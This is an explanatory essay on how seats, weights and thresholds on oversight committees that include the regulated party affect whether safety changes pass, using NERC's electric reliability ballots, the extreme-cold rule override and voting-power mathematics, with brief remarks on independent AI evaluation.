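# Voting and Veto Rules on Oversight Committees That Include the Party Being Assessed

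## Who sits on these committees and how a safety change is decided

Many bodies that write or enforce safety requirements give seats and votes to the organisations that must follow them. One is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that develops mandatory reliability rules for North America's electric grid. The companies that own power plants and transmission lines vote on these rules, along with customers, regulators and a few other groups. A rule on preparing power plants for extreme cold received about 45 percent support in its last ballot, short of the two thirds it needed. In January 2025, NERC's board used a special power to advance the rule anyway (NERC, 2025), and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) later approved it, effective October 1, 2025.

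Similar committees exist for factories, fisheries, medicines and company accounts, and some people now want them for artificial intelligence. They differ in who sits on them and how they count votes, which can determine whether a safety change is approved. A safety change here means a new or stricter requirement, a required fix, or a decision to delay or stop an activity on safety grounds.

### The parties and where they stand

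The assessed party is the organisation whose product, conduct or safety the committee judges or regulates. It is also an operator if it runs the system under review, such as a power plant, factory or AI model. A funder is whoever pays for the oversight body or holds a financial stake in the assessed party. An independent member has no financial or employment ties to an assessed party or a funder.

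Classifying actual committee members takes some care. The people NERC's board appointed to its technical committee in February 2026 included an employee of Calpine, an operator that generates power, and an employee of Google, in a seat for large customers, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). Google is probably a counterweight to the power companies on many questions, but it is much closer to being an assessed party on the risks that data centres and other computing loads pose to the grid, which were the subject of an alert the same board approved in April. Working for a trade association doesn't make someone independent either. The nominee for vice-chair of another NERC committee that year came from the Electric Power Supply Association, which represents competitive power suppliers.

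The party being assessed may have a vote, as a power company does at NERC. In other cases, the party has no seat but one of its investors may vote. For example, an adviser who owns shares in a drug company might sit on the panel judging that company's drug.

An assessed party can also have no vote but still be able to block oversight, because the oversight can't happen unless it agrees. Outside testing of AI models mostly works this way. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations that typically take place when developers opt in, or when developers commission and pay for them. A developer controls the data, the logs and access to the model, so it can end an evaluation or keep it shallow without a vote. If it also pays the evaluator, it is both the assessed party and the funder.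 Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitration authority to make binding decisions on access disputes, which would take the final decision away from the developer.

### From proposal to enforcement

A safety change passes through several groups before it becomes binding, and the vote is only one of the points where it can fail. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) sets out the sequence NERC follows.

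Anyone may propose a rule. Before drafting begins, an elected Standards Committee, whose chair in early 2026 worked for an electric cooperative, accepts the request, sends it back, delays it or rejects it. The committee needs "good cause" to reject a request and must explain the rejection in writing within ten days.

The Standards Committee appoints a team of industry experts to draft each rule. The team has final authority over technical details, and NERC's staff advise it but don't vote. The committee can't dictate the technical content, but it can return the work, reject it, or disband the team. One permitted reason for disbanding a team is that it can't produce a rule the industry will agree on, so the expected vote influences the text long before voting begins.

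A public comment period follows, lasting at least 45 days in the first round. No commenter can stop a rule at this stage, but comments can lead to a redraft and another ballot, and the manual does not limit the number of rounds. After several large and sudden losses of solar power, NERC published recommendations in November 2020. The project to make companies report such events began in May 2023, and the first draft got 32.34 percent approval that September. The rule came before the board for adoption in June 2026.

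NERC groups members with similar stakes into ten voting categories, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and small customers. To pass, a proposal needs responses from at least 75 percent of those who signed up for the ballot and two thirds of the weighted vote. Before the final round, a "no" vote counts only if it comes with a written comment. Members can also block a rule by not voting. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes a hypothetical proposal that wins more than two thirds of the vote but fails because too few members returned a ballot. After a failed vote, the Standards Committee may try again, refer the matter elsewhere or end the work.

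Once a rule passes, the voters can no longer stop it. It goes to NERC's board, which may adopt or reject it but may not modify it. In the United States, FERC must then approve it.

Under NERC's *Rules of Procedure*, appeals over how NERC developed a rule follow the same manual. The manual allows appeals against inaction as well as action, so both supporters and opponents of a change can use them.

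Once the rule is in force, a company can't use its vote to avoid an individual penalty. It can ask for a formal interpretation of a requirement. The interpretation also goes to a ballot, but it can't change the requirement's scope. Retiring a rule takes the same two-thirds vote as passing one.

The voters also have a say over the procedure. When the board accepted a package of reforms in February 2026, it asked the Standards Committee to put the rewritten manual to a ballot.

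### The terms of a vote

Seven terms recur in nearly every committee of this kind.

- Threshold: the number or share of votes a proposal needs in order to pass. At NERC it is two thirds.
- Weighted vote: a vote that counts for more or less than one, according to membership class, size or money. In a Texas scheme that FERC (2009) reviewed, the state's grid operator had a quarter of a vote and each of seven groups of market participants had a whole one, so passage took 4.83 votes out of 7.25.
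- Veto: the power of one member or group to stop a decision whatever the others want. NERC's board could refuse a rule that every voter supported.
- Blocking minority: a group too small to pass a proposal but large enough to stop it. If all ten of NERC's categories carry full weight, four of them voting solidly "no" are enough, since the other six make only 60 percent.
- Default outcome: what happens if the committee fails to reach a decision. For as long as the rule on solar losses was stuck, NERC had to rely on voluntary reports.
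- Override: the power of another body to adopt a measure that the committee's vote rejected. NERC's board used one for the cold-weather rule.
- Recusal: a member's withdrawal from a vote, and sometimes from the discussion, because of a conflict of interest. The vice-chair of NERC's Reliability Issues Steering Committee must keep out of the process for selecting its leaders while seeking re-election.

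That recusal rule covers a conflict over the vice-chair's own post, but not a power company voting on rules that will cost it money. NERC opens its ballots to everyone a rule materially affects, so the company's financial stake, which a drug panel would probably treat as a conflict of interest, qualifies it to vote.

### Why seat the assessed party

The most common argument for including people who run power plants is that they know which pipes freeze, how long a repair takes and what a rule's wording would require of them in bad conditions. A committee without them can write a rule that nobody can follow, or one that achieves nothing when followed. When a NERC task force surveyed the industry in 2025, many respondents wanted to keep the ballot, partly because it draws on this expertise. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) reports that they also defended the two-thirds threshold as a "guardrail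 against poorly supported standards".

Supporters also expect companies to comply more willingly with a rule they helped to write. This is plausible, especially where inspectors are few and a regulator depends on companies to report their own failures. In the announcement overriding the ballot, Ken DeFontes, then chair of NERC's board, called consensus building an important part of NERC's success. He is not a neutral witness, though, and his remark isn't evidence about compliance.

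Oversight also needs money to pay skilled people. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues treat it as an open design question how evaluators can be financially independent of developers without burdening taxpayers. Excluding the industry's money before anyone has found a replacement could leave very little oversight at all.

Assessed parties also vote for rules that bind them. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), itself a voter, reports in its *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026) that a rule on transmission planning passed with 82.6 percent in May 2026. NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) reports that a revised rule on keeping solar plants and similar generators connected through disturbances got 88.12 percent in July. The council voted against the revised rule, so a rule can win a large majority even when some voters concerned with reliability oppose it.

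### Why keep it out

Delay is the most visible drawback. An earlier version of the cold-weather rule also failed a ballot, in 2023, and DeFontes warned that NERC might miss FERC's February 2024 deadline, Utility Dive reported. Proposals to speed up the process can also fail. In 2022 a group of NERC staff, board members and committee chairs proposed a shorter comment procedure for every request that had already had technical vetting. Stakeholders didn't support it, and NERC dropped it. Staff have since seen more of these requests go through the longer procedure.

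Dilution is harder to spot, because a diluted rule counts as a success in the voting record. When FERC reviewed the first version of the cold-weather rule, it was concerned that a list of exemptions, and phrases such as "continuous run", obscured which power plants had to comply. FERC approved the next version but ordered NERC to clarify an ambiguous new term in it. An outsider will struggle to tell whether an exemption reflects sound engineering or a wish to save money, because the people who understand the engineering are often the ones who would save the money.

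An expert can be biased without intending to favour the company. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small, overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers and shares their professional circles. Bias from these ties can affect what an expert notices and which evidence they pursue.

Who votes can also bias the result. Some respondents to NERC's survey complained that large utilities can dominate by voting in several categories, while the two customer categories are chronically short of members. But some votes that look self-interested are probably the result of overwork. The task force found that some people voted "no" because they hadn't read the proposal, and that some companies' votes may not have matched what management said.

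Much of the disagreement is about whether the benefits of including assessed parties depend on giving them a vote. Committees can mostly get companies' knowledge without one. A company can explain in a written comment why a requirement won't work, and the NERC task force raised the idea of replacing the ballot with a notice-and-comment process like the one FERC uses for its own rules. Supporters of a vote object that companies may share what they know more freely when they can bargain with it. Willing compliance may well depend on a vote, since companies might regard a consultation they can't win as a formality. NERC seems to have settled on keeping a vote. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the recommendations NERC's board accepted in 2026 include a "streamlined balloting structure".

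### Two kinds of error

A committee can err by rejecting a safety change that is needed or by adopting one that isn't. Delaying a needed change counts as wrongful rejection, because the rule is missing during the delay, and diluting one counts as partial rejection. Needless changes include expensive rules that prevent nothing and rules that make things worse, for instance by leading operators to spend money on a minor hazard instead of a serious one.

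With the same proposals and voters, a higher threshold stops more bad rules but also more good ones. To pass fewer bad rules and block fewer good ones, a committee needs better judgement. According to the argument from knowledge, including the party being assessed improves the committee's judgement, while according to the argument from bias it does not.

The two errors also harm different people. Power companies are the first to pay for a useless rule on winter equipment, though they may pass some of the cost to customers, while much of the harm from rejecting a useful rule falls on households left without heat. A company voting in its own interest will therefore worry more about needless rules than the public would, even if it is honest and well informed. Customers are biased too, because they may favour a precaution when they don't expect to see its cost.

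Ballot results also don't show how often these votes reach the wrong decision. An 88 percent majority might mean that members recognised a good rule, or that the drafting team had already removed whatever they disliked. A failed ballot might mean obstruction or a bad draft. Judging the result requires an outside assessment of whether the change was needed, which usually doesn't exist. The cold-weather rule is easier to judge than most because the grid had lost large amounts of generation in the storms of 2021 and 2022, and FERC had ordered a revision before the companies voted it down.

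## How seats, weights and thresholds set the odds of adoption

A committee member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. A member has influence when its vote can change the result, and how often that happens depends on the threshold and how everyone else votes. Some measures of influence use only the voting rules, but estimating the chance that a safety change passes also requires assuming how each member is likely to vote.

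### How much a vote is worth

Suppose three members, A, B and C, hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The usual notation for this weighted voting game is [51; 50, 49, 1], with the threshold first. A proposal can pass with the votes of A and B, A and C, or all three. B and C have only 50 votes between them, so no proposal can pass without A.

The Banzhaf index counts the voting combinations in which a member can change the result. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) defined voting power as the fraction of all possible combinations in which a person could do this by changing their vote. New York's highest court had already adopted some of the arguments of Banzhaf, a lawyer, when it ruled against two weighted voting plans for county boards.

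In the example, A's vote is critical to all three winning combinations. B's vote is critical only when A and B win without C, and C's only when A and C win without B. A therefore has three of the five critical votes. The Banzhaf shares are 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C, so B has the same power with 49 votes as C has with one.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). It is based on the orders in which members could join a proposal's supporters one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal. A, B and C can join in six orders. A is pivotal in four, and B and C in one each, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

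If the threshold rises to 67, A and C together no longer have enough votes, so a proposal passes only if A and B both support it. Under both indices, A and B each have half the power and C has none. B now has a veto, although its number of votes hasn't changed, and C can still vote but can't affect any result.

A member can have a vote that never affects the outcome. The tutorial *The Shapley-Shubik power index for weighted voting games* gives the example of the 1958 council of the European Economic Community, where the six countries had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Luxembourg's one vote would have mattered only if the other countries had cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

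*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes the Banzhaf index as a measure of influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley-Shubik index came from the theory of games in which the winners divide a fixed prize. The Banzhaf index seems the better fit for safety rules, because a rule also affects the safety or finances of people who voted against it and of many who had no vote.

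Comparing shares of power can also hide the effect of the threshold. In a committee of nine with one vote each, both indices give every member one ninth of the power whether a proposal needs five, seven or nine votes. Felsenthal and Machover say Banzhaf's followers began scaling his numbers to add up to one, and they consider this a source of mistakes because the total amount of power isn't fixed. Finding out how likely a safety change is to pass requires calculating the odds directly.

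### A committee of nine

Suppose a committee of nine members, with one vote each, is considering a costly but necessary safety change. Three members represent operators and are certain to oppose it. Each of the six independent members has a 0.7 chance of supporting it, whatever the others do.

The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k out of n members vote "yes" when each does so with probability p:

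C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k members from n. If the proposal needs five votes, at least five of the six independent members must support it. There are six ways for exactly five to do so and one way for all six, so the chance of adoption is:

6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ = 0.42

If the proposal needs six votes, all six independent members must support it, and the chance of adoption is 0.7⁶, or 12 percent. If it needs seven, it can't pass, because the other three members won't support it. If all nine members instead vote independently, each with a 0.7 chance of support, the chance of adoption is 90 percent when five votes are needed, 73 percent for six and 46 percent for seven.

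The first permanent opponent lowers the chance of adoption by less than each of the next few, so a committee designer who sees little harm in one operator seat may underestimate the harm of a third. With five votes required, replacing one of nine independent voters with a permanent opponent lowers the chance of adoption from 90 to 81 percent. A second lowers it to 65 percent, a third to 42 and a fourth to 17. A fifth makes adoption impossible.

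Operators could reply that their seats make the committee more careful about needless rules. Suppose each independent member has a 0.3 chance of supporting a needless change. If all nine members are independent and five votes are required, the change passes about 10 percent of the time. If three of the nine are operators who vote against it, it passes about 1 percent of the time, which is a real benefit.

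If nine independent voters raised their threshold to seven votes, they would adopt 46 percent of necessary changes and 0.4 percent of needless ones. A committee of nine with a threshold of five and three operators that always vote "no" does worse on both counts, adopting 42 percent and 1.1 percent. The operators' votes add no information about which changes are necessary, whereas raising the threshold leaves all nine members using their judgement.

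Operators have information that may help the independent members judge better. To bring adoption of necessary changes back to 90 percent at a threshold of five, it would have to raise each independent member's chance of support from 0.7 to about 0.91. That is a large improvement to expect from hearing three operators, though it may be realistic in a very technical field.

### Why a bloc matters more than its share of seats

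The operators hold three of the nine seats in every version of this example. If they judged proposals as the independent members do, the chance of adoption would stay at 90 percent however many seats they held. Counting seats is therefore a weak test of a committee's balance. A better test is whether some of its members will vote the same way on the proposals that matter.

Even a bloc with no fixed opinion has influence far out of proportion to its size. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered nine voters who each decide by a coin flip under simple majority rule. When everyone votes separately, each voter has a 27 percent chance of being decisive. If three of them form a bloc, they all vote for whichever side most of the three prefer. The bloc decides the outcome whenever two, three or four of the other six vote "yes", which happens in 50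 of 64 combinations, or 78 percent. Each member of the bloc then has a 39 percent chance of being decisive, while each outsider's chance falls to 16 percent.

Unlike the members of Gelman's bloc, operators usually share an interest in avoiding the cost, so they may vote alike without an agreement. To separate the effect of voting together from that of a fixed position, suppose the three operators always vote together but have a 0.7 chance of supporting the necessary change. The middle column of this table gives the chance of adoption in that case.

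| Votes required | Operators always opposed | Operators vote together, 0.7 chance of support | All nine vote independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 82% | 90% |
| 6 | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| 7 | 0% | 52% | 46% |

A bloc lowers the chance of adoption mostly because its position is fixed. Voting together, by itself, lowers the chance by 8 percentage points at a threshold of five but raises it at seven, because a persuadable bloc delivers three votes at once. So a committee may be able to tolerate a group of engineers who follow one trusted colleague, but not a group of companies with a settled policy.

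The outsiders can also form a bloc. Gelman's model gives them a reason to, although he found that members have less power on average when everyone forms blocs. In the operator example, the six independent members could agree beforehand to vote together for any change that at least four of them support. A necessary change would then pass 74 percent of the time, up from 42 percent at a threshold of five and 12 percent at a threshold of six. A needless change would pass 7 percent of the time at either threshold, up from 1 percent or less. The agreement would have no effect at a threshold of seven.

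### The smallest blocking minority

A threshold of seven defeats the independent members because three votes are then enough to block. If a committee has N votes and a proposal needs M of them, the smallest blocking minority is:

N − M + 1

A group can block a proposal if it holds more votes than the total minus the threshold. With nine votes, blocking takes five votes at a threshold of five, four at a threshold of six and three at a threshold of seven. The same rule applies to weighted votes, including fractional ones. In the Texas scheme, anything above 2.42 of the 7.25 votes could block, so three of the seven industry groups were enough if each voted solidly "no".

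If a safety change needs a set share of the vote to pass, any share above one minus that threshold can block it. At a threshold of two thirds, slightly more than a third of the vote can block it. The change needs two votes in favour for every vote against, so each supporter counts for half as much as an opponent.

Rounding and absence can matter as much as the stated threshold. Suppose a committee has six independent members and three operators, and a proposal needs two thirds of the members present. When all nine attend, it needs six votes, so the operators can't block it on their own. If one independent member is ill, two thirds of eight is 5.33, so the proposal still needs six votes. Only five independent members are present, so the three operators can block any proposal. If the rules instead require a fixed number of votes, every absent supporter has the same effect as a "no". Either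 way, operators who can send someone to every meeting have an advantage over volunteers who can't always attend.

Shapley and Shubik noticed that when several bodies must all approve a measure, making it easier to block measures in one body usually raises that body's share of the total power. A company that can influence only one committee in a chain of approvals therefore has a reason to want that committee to have a high voting threshold.

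### Power to act and power to prevent action

The Banzhaf index doesn't distinguish between the power to pass a proposal and the power to block one. This distinction is essential for a safety change, because a failed vote usually leaves the existing rules in place. The American sociologist James Coleman introduced separate measures in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), where he asked why some bodies find it so hard to act. He connected weak power to act with the difficulty of restraining public nuisances such as water pollution, and he calculated that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council left it nearly unable to act.

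His measures start by listing every possible combination of "yes" and "no" votes and treating them as equally likely:

- The committee's power to act is the fraction of all combinations in which the proposal passes.
- A member's power to prevent action is the fraction of passing combinations in which the member could defeat the proposal by switching to "no".
- A member's power to initiate action is the fraction of failing combinations in which the member could pass the proposal by switching to "yes".

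Applied to the nine-seat committee, with the three operators treated as one member holding three votes, they give these results:

| Votes required | Committee's power to act | Operators' power to prevent | Operators' power to initiate | Operators' Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 6 | 34% | 95% | 48% | 64% |
| 7 | 17% | 100% | 21% | 34% |

The last column gives the operators' Banzhaf power, which is the fraction of all combinations in which their votes decide the result. A threshold of seven gives the operators a veto, but their Banzhaf power falls as the threshold rises because they lose much of their ability to get things passed. That loss may not bother a company that mostly wants to avoid new requirements, so the column alone can be misleading. The Shapley–Shubik index does not reflect the change, since it gives the operators 3/7 of the power at all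 three thresholds.

The two powers are equal at a threshold of five because exactly half of the combinations pass. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) points out that the distinction matters only when a body requires more than a simple majority. Many safety committees do, and a company can then gain more from lobbying over the threshold than from another seat.

The committee's power to act also depends on blocs. If all nine members voted separately, that power would be 25 percent at a threshold of six and 9 percent at seven, both lower than in the table. Coleman observed that coalitions can raise or lower a body's power to act, depending on their internal rules. Here the bloc raises it only because the calculation assumes the operators are equally likely to vote for or against.

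### The Condorcet jury theorem

An older argument for letting a committee vote, rather than leaving the decision to one expert, comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. He imagined a group choosing by majority between two options, one of which is better. Each voter independently has the same chance, above 1/2, of choosing correctly. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts how he used this model to argue that a correct decision becomes more likely as more people take part. The probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

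If each member has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority on a committee of three is right 78 percent of the time, on a committee of five 84 percent and on a committee of nine 90 percent. The theorem also shows that adding members helps only if each is right more than half the time. If each has a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority on a committee of nine is right just 27 percent of the time.

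An operator that opposes every change is right only when the change is unnecessary. If half of all proposals are necessary, the operator does no better than a coin flip. If most are unnecessary, its record will look good, even though it has shown no ability to tell which changes are necessary.

The theorem concerns simple majorities. Under a higher threshold, enlarging a committee can make it less likely to adopt a necessary change. In a large group of independent voters, the share voting "yes" settles close to p, each member's chance of voting "yes", so a larger committee becomes less likely to reach a threshold above p. If nine members each have a 0.7 chance of supporting a change, it gets at least seven votes 46 percent of the time. If the committee doubles to 18 and the threshold to 14, the chance falls to 33 percent. Adding members to bring in more independent judgement could therefore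 make necessary changes harder to adopt unless the required share of votes is lowered.

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups judge better than small ones but still make mistakes. Members of a safety committee read the same test results and often trained in the same places. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) examines another source of dependence, the influence of opinion leaders.

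*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example of how much shared errors can lower a majority's accuracy. All members have the same chance of being right on a given question, but that chance varies with the question's difficulty and is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100 percent. Each member is right 70 percent of the time on average, but most members are wrong together on the hard questions, so the majority's success rate can't exceed 83 percent however many members there are. Nine fully independent members who were each right 70 percent of the time would reach 90 percent.

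If the six independent members of the nine-seat committee all followed the same consultant, who is right 70 percent of the time, the committee would act more often than if they judged separately. At a threshold of five or six votes, it would adopt 70 percent of necessary changes despite the operators' opposition, but it would also adopt 30 percent of needless ones.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Krishna Ladha that negative dependence between groups, where one tends to be right when another is wrong, can make a majority more accurate even when some voters know little. This is probably the best mathematical case for seating people with different interests, such as operators and workers, since their mistakes may partly cancel out. That argument requires each side to respond to evidence, because two groups with fixed positions would only cancel out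 each other's votes.

Giving better judges more votes can help too. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that an arbitrary collection of independent voters is very unlikely to satisfy the theorem unless their weights are linked to how well they reason. Weights based on a company's size or financial contribution lack this link unless larger companies know more.

### What the models leave out

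Power indices ignore members' preferences. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *The Banzhaf Model*, notes that a winning combination of two members counts even if they always vote on opposite sides. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) proposes a version of the Banzhaf index that accounts for how easily members can work together, but someone still has to supply that information. Banzhaf stated that his method measures the power built into the rules, which may differ from a person's actual influence in a particular vote.

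There is evidence that voting power calculated by assuming random votes can differ greatly from actual voting power. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that assumption against American and European election results and rejected it. It overestimated how often large districts have close elections, and therefore how much power their voters had. A committee of nine is a very different setting, but its members don't vote at random either.

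In the nine-seat example, how often the operators' bloc decides the result depends on the preferences of the six independent members. If they vote at random, the bloc is decisive 78 percent of the time at a threshold of five and 34 percent at seven. If each has a 0.7 chance of supporting the change, those figures become 57 and 74 percent. A high threshold therefore makes the operators decisive more often when the others favour the change, which is when a safety advocate would worry about them.

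The figure of 0.7 can't be checked, because nobody can observe a member's chance of being right on a real proposal. That chance would also differ between members and change during discussion. Members may also vote strategically or abstain. Felsenthal and Machover note that an abstention by a permanent member of the Security Council has a different effect from a "yes" or a "no", so a model with only two choices can't represent the Council's rules.

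Committees can also vote again. If each vote were independent, a proposal with a 42 percent chance of adoption in one round would have a 66 percent chance of passing within two rounds and an 80 percent chance within three. The actual chances would be lower because members are likely to repeat their earlier votes unless the proposal changes or they learn something new. At a threshold of seven, the proposal could not pass in any round while the operators remained opposed.

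The models' most serious gap is that they treat the proposal as fixed. Proposals usually change, and a drafting team can rewrite one to win votes. Winning over one operator in the nine-seat committee raises the chance of adoption from 42 to 74 percent at a threshold of five votes, and from 12 to 42 percent at six. At seven, the proposal can't pass without an operator's vote, and with one its chance is only 12 percent.

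Suppose the operator will support the rule only if it includes an exemption that makes it less effective, and the independent members remain as likely to support it as before. At a threshold of five, the weaker rule does more good on average than the original if it keeps at least 57 percent of the benefit. At six, it needs to keep only 28 percent. At seven, the original can't pass, so a weaker rule with any benefit is an improvement. A drafting team that cares only about safety would therefore accept weaker rules as the threshold rises.

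## Weighted votes by industry group

NERC counts votes by industry group, so a group with 200 voters has no more say than a group with ten. This stops the group with the most voters from controlling the result, but it doesn't ensure that a needed rule will pass. In 2024, voters repeatedly rejected two power plant rules that FERC had ordered, and NERC's board had to step in.

### Who can vote

Any organisation or person that fits one of NERC's ten voting categories, called segments, can join the Registered Ballot Body, the list of potential voters. Joining requires no fee or membership of another organisation. A company and its affiliates get one vote in each segment for which they qualify, so a utility that owns power lines and power plants, supplies households and trades electricity could vote in four segments. If many utilities do all four, the ten segments represent fewer than ten separate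 interests.

Voters sign up separately for each proposed rule, during the first 30 days of the first comment period. Once voting starts, nobody can normally join or leave until the project ends, which may take several ballots. Some respondents to NERC's 2025 survey complained that this shut them out after a project's scope had changed. Each ballot lasts ten days, but NERC extends it if too few members have responded, which makes it harder to block a rule by not voting.

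NERC reported that membership of the ballot body fell by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024, and that only a small share of eligible organisations had joined. Four of the ten segments have never had enough voters to receive their full voting weight.

### How NERC counts the votes

Under NERC's manual, each segment's result is its "yes" votes divided by its "yes" votes plus its "no" votes with comments. The count leaves out abstentions and missing ballots. A segment with ten or more counted votes has a weight of one, and a smaller segment has a tenth for each vote. If segment i casts aᵢ "yes" votes and nᵢ "no" votes with comments, its weight wᵢ is the smaller of 1 and (aᵢ + nᵢ)/10, and the rule's approval is:

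Σ [wᵢ × aᵢ/(aᵢ + nᵢ)] ÷ Σ wᵢ

The rule passes if the answer is at least two thirds. NERC illustrates the method with a hypothetical ballot of 496 members:

| Segment | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 200 | 40 | 83.3% |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Load-serving entities (utilities that supply customers) | 60 | 35 | 63.2% |
| Transmission-dependent utilities (which rely on others' lines) | 50 | 20 | 71.4% |
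| Electric generators | 7 | 10 | 41.2% |
| Brokers, aggregators and marketers | 6 | 4 | 60.0% |
| Large electricity users | 0 | 0 | not counted |
| Small electricity users | 0 | 0 | not counted |
| Regulators and other government bodies | 8 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Regional reliability organisations | 7 | 3 | 70.0% |

All eight segments that voted have full weight, so approval is the average of their shares, 68.6 percent, and the rule narrowly passes. A simple count of the votes would have given 74.9 percent. No customer voted for or against the rule, since the only large customer in the pool abstained and none of the ten small customers returned a ballot.

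One vote counts for much more in some industry groups than in others. The rule would have failed if three of the seven generators who voted "yes" had voted "no", or if two of the regulators had switched. Among transmission owners, it would have taken 38 switched votes to defeat the rule.

If every vote counted equally, the transmission owners would have cast 52 percent of the votes and could have blocked any rule by themselves. Many respondents to NERC's survey instead wanted votes weighted by a rule's impact on the voter, which would require someone to define impact. If it means the cost of compliance, power companies would gain weight on the rules that bind them, but if it means the harm from a blackout, customers would gain weight.

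The reduced weight for small segments prevents one or two people from controlling a whole segment's vote. Four large customers have a combined weight of 0.4, though each still counts for 24 times as much as one of the 240 transmission owners. Customers have little influence in these ballots mostly because few of them take part. Six more large customers would bring that segment to full weight.

When some segments have few voters, the other segments can also block a rule more easily. In NERC's example, where the total weight is eight, three segments voting solidly "no" are enough to block a rule, rather than four.

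According to the manual, no single interest category can defeat a proposal, which is true if the other categories support the proposal strongly. With ten full segments, if one votes unanimously "no", the other nine need to average 74 percent support. If two do, the remaining eight need 83 percent, and if three do, the remaining seven need 95 percent.

### The cold-weather ballots

In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas and the south-central United States left more than 4.5 million people without power, and at least 210 people died. Grid operators had to cut off more customers than in any other controlled power cut in US history, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). Federal staff investigated and made 28 recommendations, including stronger rules on preparing for cold.

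In October 2022, NERC filed its first rule on preparing power plants for extreme cold. FERC approved it in February 2023 but ordered NERC to clarify which plants had to comply, shorten the deadlines, and limit when an owner could claim a "constraint", meaning a reason it couldn't carry out a fix for freezing problems. NERC filed a second version in February 2024. FERC approved it on June 27 but found that some of its concerns remained, and gave NERC until March 27, 2025, to make five more changes.

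This schedule was tight for a process with a 45-day first comment period. NERC's *Project 2024-03 Revisions to EOP-012-2* (2024) shows that the Standards Committee didn't expect to appoint a drafting team until August. Two drafts of the third version, EOP-012-3, then failed. The second got 44.54 percent. NERC had held a technical conference on the disputed issues, but it described the result as only a 2 percent improvement on the previous ballot.

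The rule that was voted down would have cost power-plant owners money, but opposition must have extended well beyond their segment. Generators have only one of the ten segments. Even if all of them had voted "no" and every segment had carried full weight, support in the other nine would have averaged just under 50 percent.

Some of that opposition probably still came from plant owners, since a utility with power plants can also vote as a transmission owner or a supplier. Other voters had reasons unrelated to their own costs. Some could think the existing rule was enough, because better preparation had already helped the grid through more recent storms, as NERC acknowledged. Others could want a stricter or clearer rule. A company might be willing to pay for winter equipment but object to wording that left it unsure whether an inspector would accept its paperwork.

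The drafters also had limited room to persuade opponents. FERC had told NERC which five problems to fix, so voters who disliked the fixes themselves couldn't get much from another draft. That may be why the second draft gained so little additional support.

### Overriding the vote

Section 321 of NERC's rules lets the board intervene when voters reject a rule that responds to certain orders from a regulator. The board went more than a decade without using this power, then used it twice in about five months.

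The first occasion, in August 2024, concerned how solar farms, wind farms and batteries respond to grid disturbances. They connect through inverters, electronic devices that can disconnect or cut their output when voltage or frequency changes suddenly. The proposed rule, PRC-029-1, would require this equipment to stay connected and keep working, which engineers call ride-through. It had failed several ballots, and FERC's deadline was November 4. Two other projects on inverter-based plants, due the same date, had already won enough votes, so voters were willing to approve some new rules for this equipment.

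The board kept the ballot. NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024) describes a plan to hold a technical conference in September, revise the draft and put it to one more vote, all within 45 days. If the draft received 60 percent approval, the board could consider adopting it. At that lower threshold, four full segments voting solidly "no" could no longer block the rule. FERC approved the rule in July 2025, according to NYSRC.

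The cold-weather draft would still have failed with a threshold of 60 percent. In January 2025 the board told the Standards Committee to prepare a new version with stakeholders and NERC staff, and to publish it by January 29 for 45 days of comment. The industry could comment but would not vote again. Committee representatives wrote the new version with drafting team members and NERC staff, NERC said, so people from the industry still helped write it.

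Industry commenters mostly supported this version, according to RTO Insider's *EOP-012*, although several wanted further revisions. This is a surprising change from the 44.54 percent support in the vote a few weeks earlier. The new text may have been better, or the commenters may have differed from the voters. Opponents may also have stopped rejecting the whole rule once they could no longer block it, and focused on the parts they could still change.

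The board voted to send the rule to FERC, and NERC filed it on April 10, two weeks after the date FERC originally set. Without the override, NERC would have needed a third ballot and a large swing in the vote.

### What the board adopted

The adopted rule responds to all five of FERC's orders:

| What FERC ordered in June 2024 | What the adopted rule provides |
|---|---|
| Clarify what counts as a constraint | A list of qualifying circumstances replaces references to "reasonable cost" and "good business practices" |
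| Have NERC check that each constraint is valid | The enforcement authority, usually one of NERC's regional bodies, reviews every claim |
| Shorten and clarify the deadlines for fixes | Owners have 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to add new measures |
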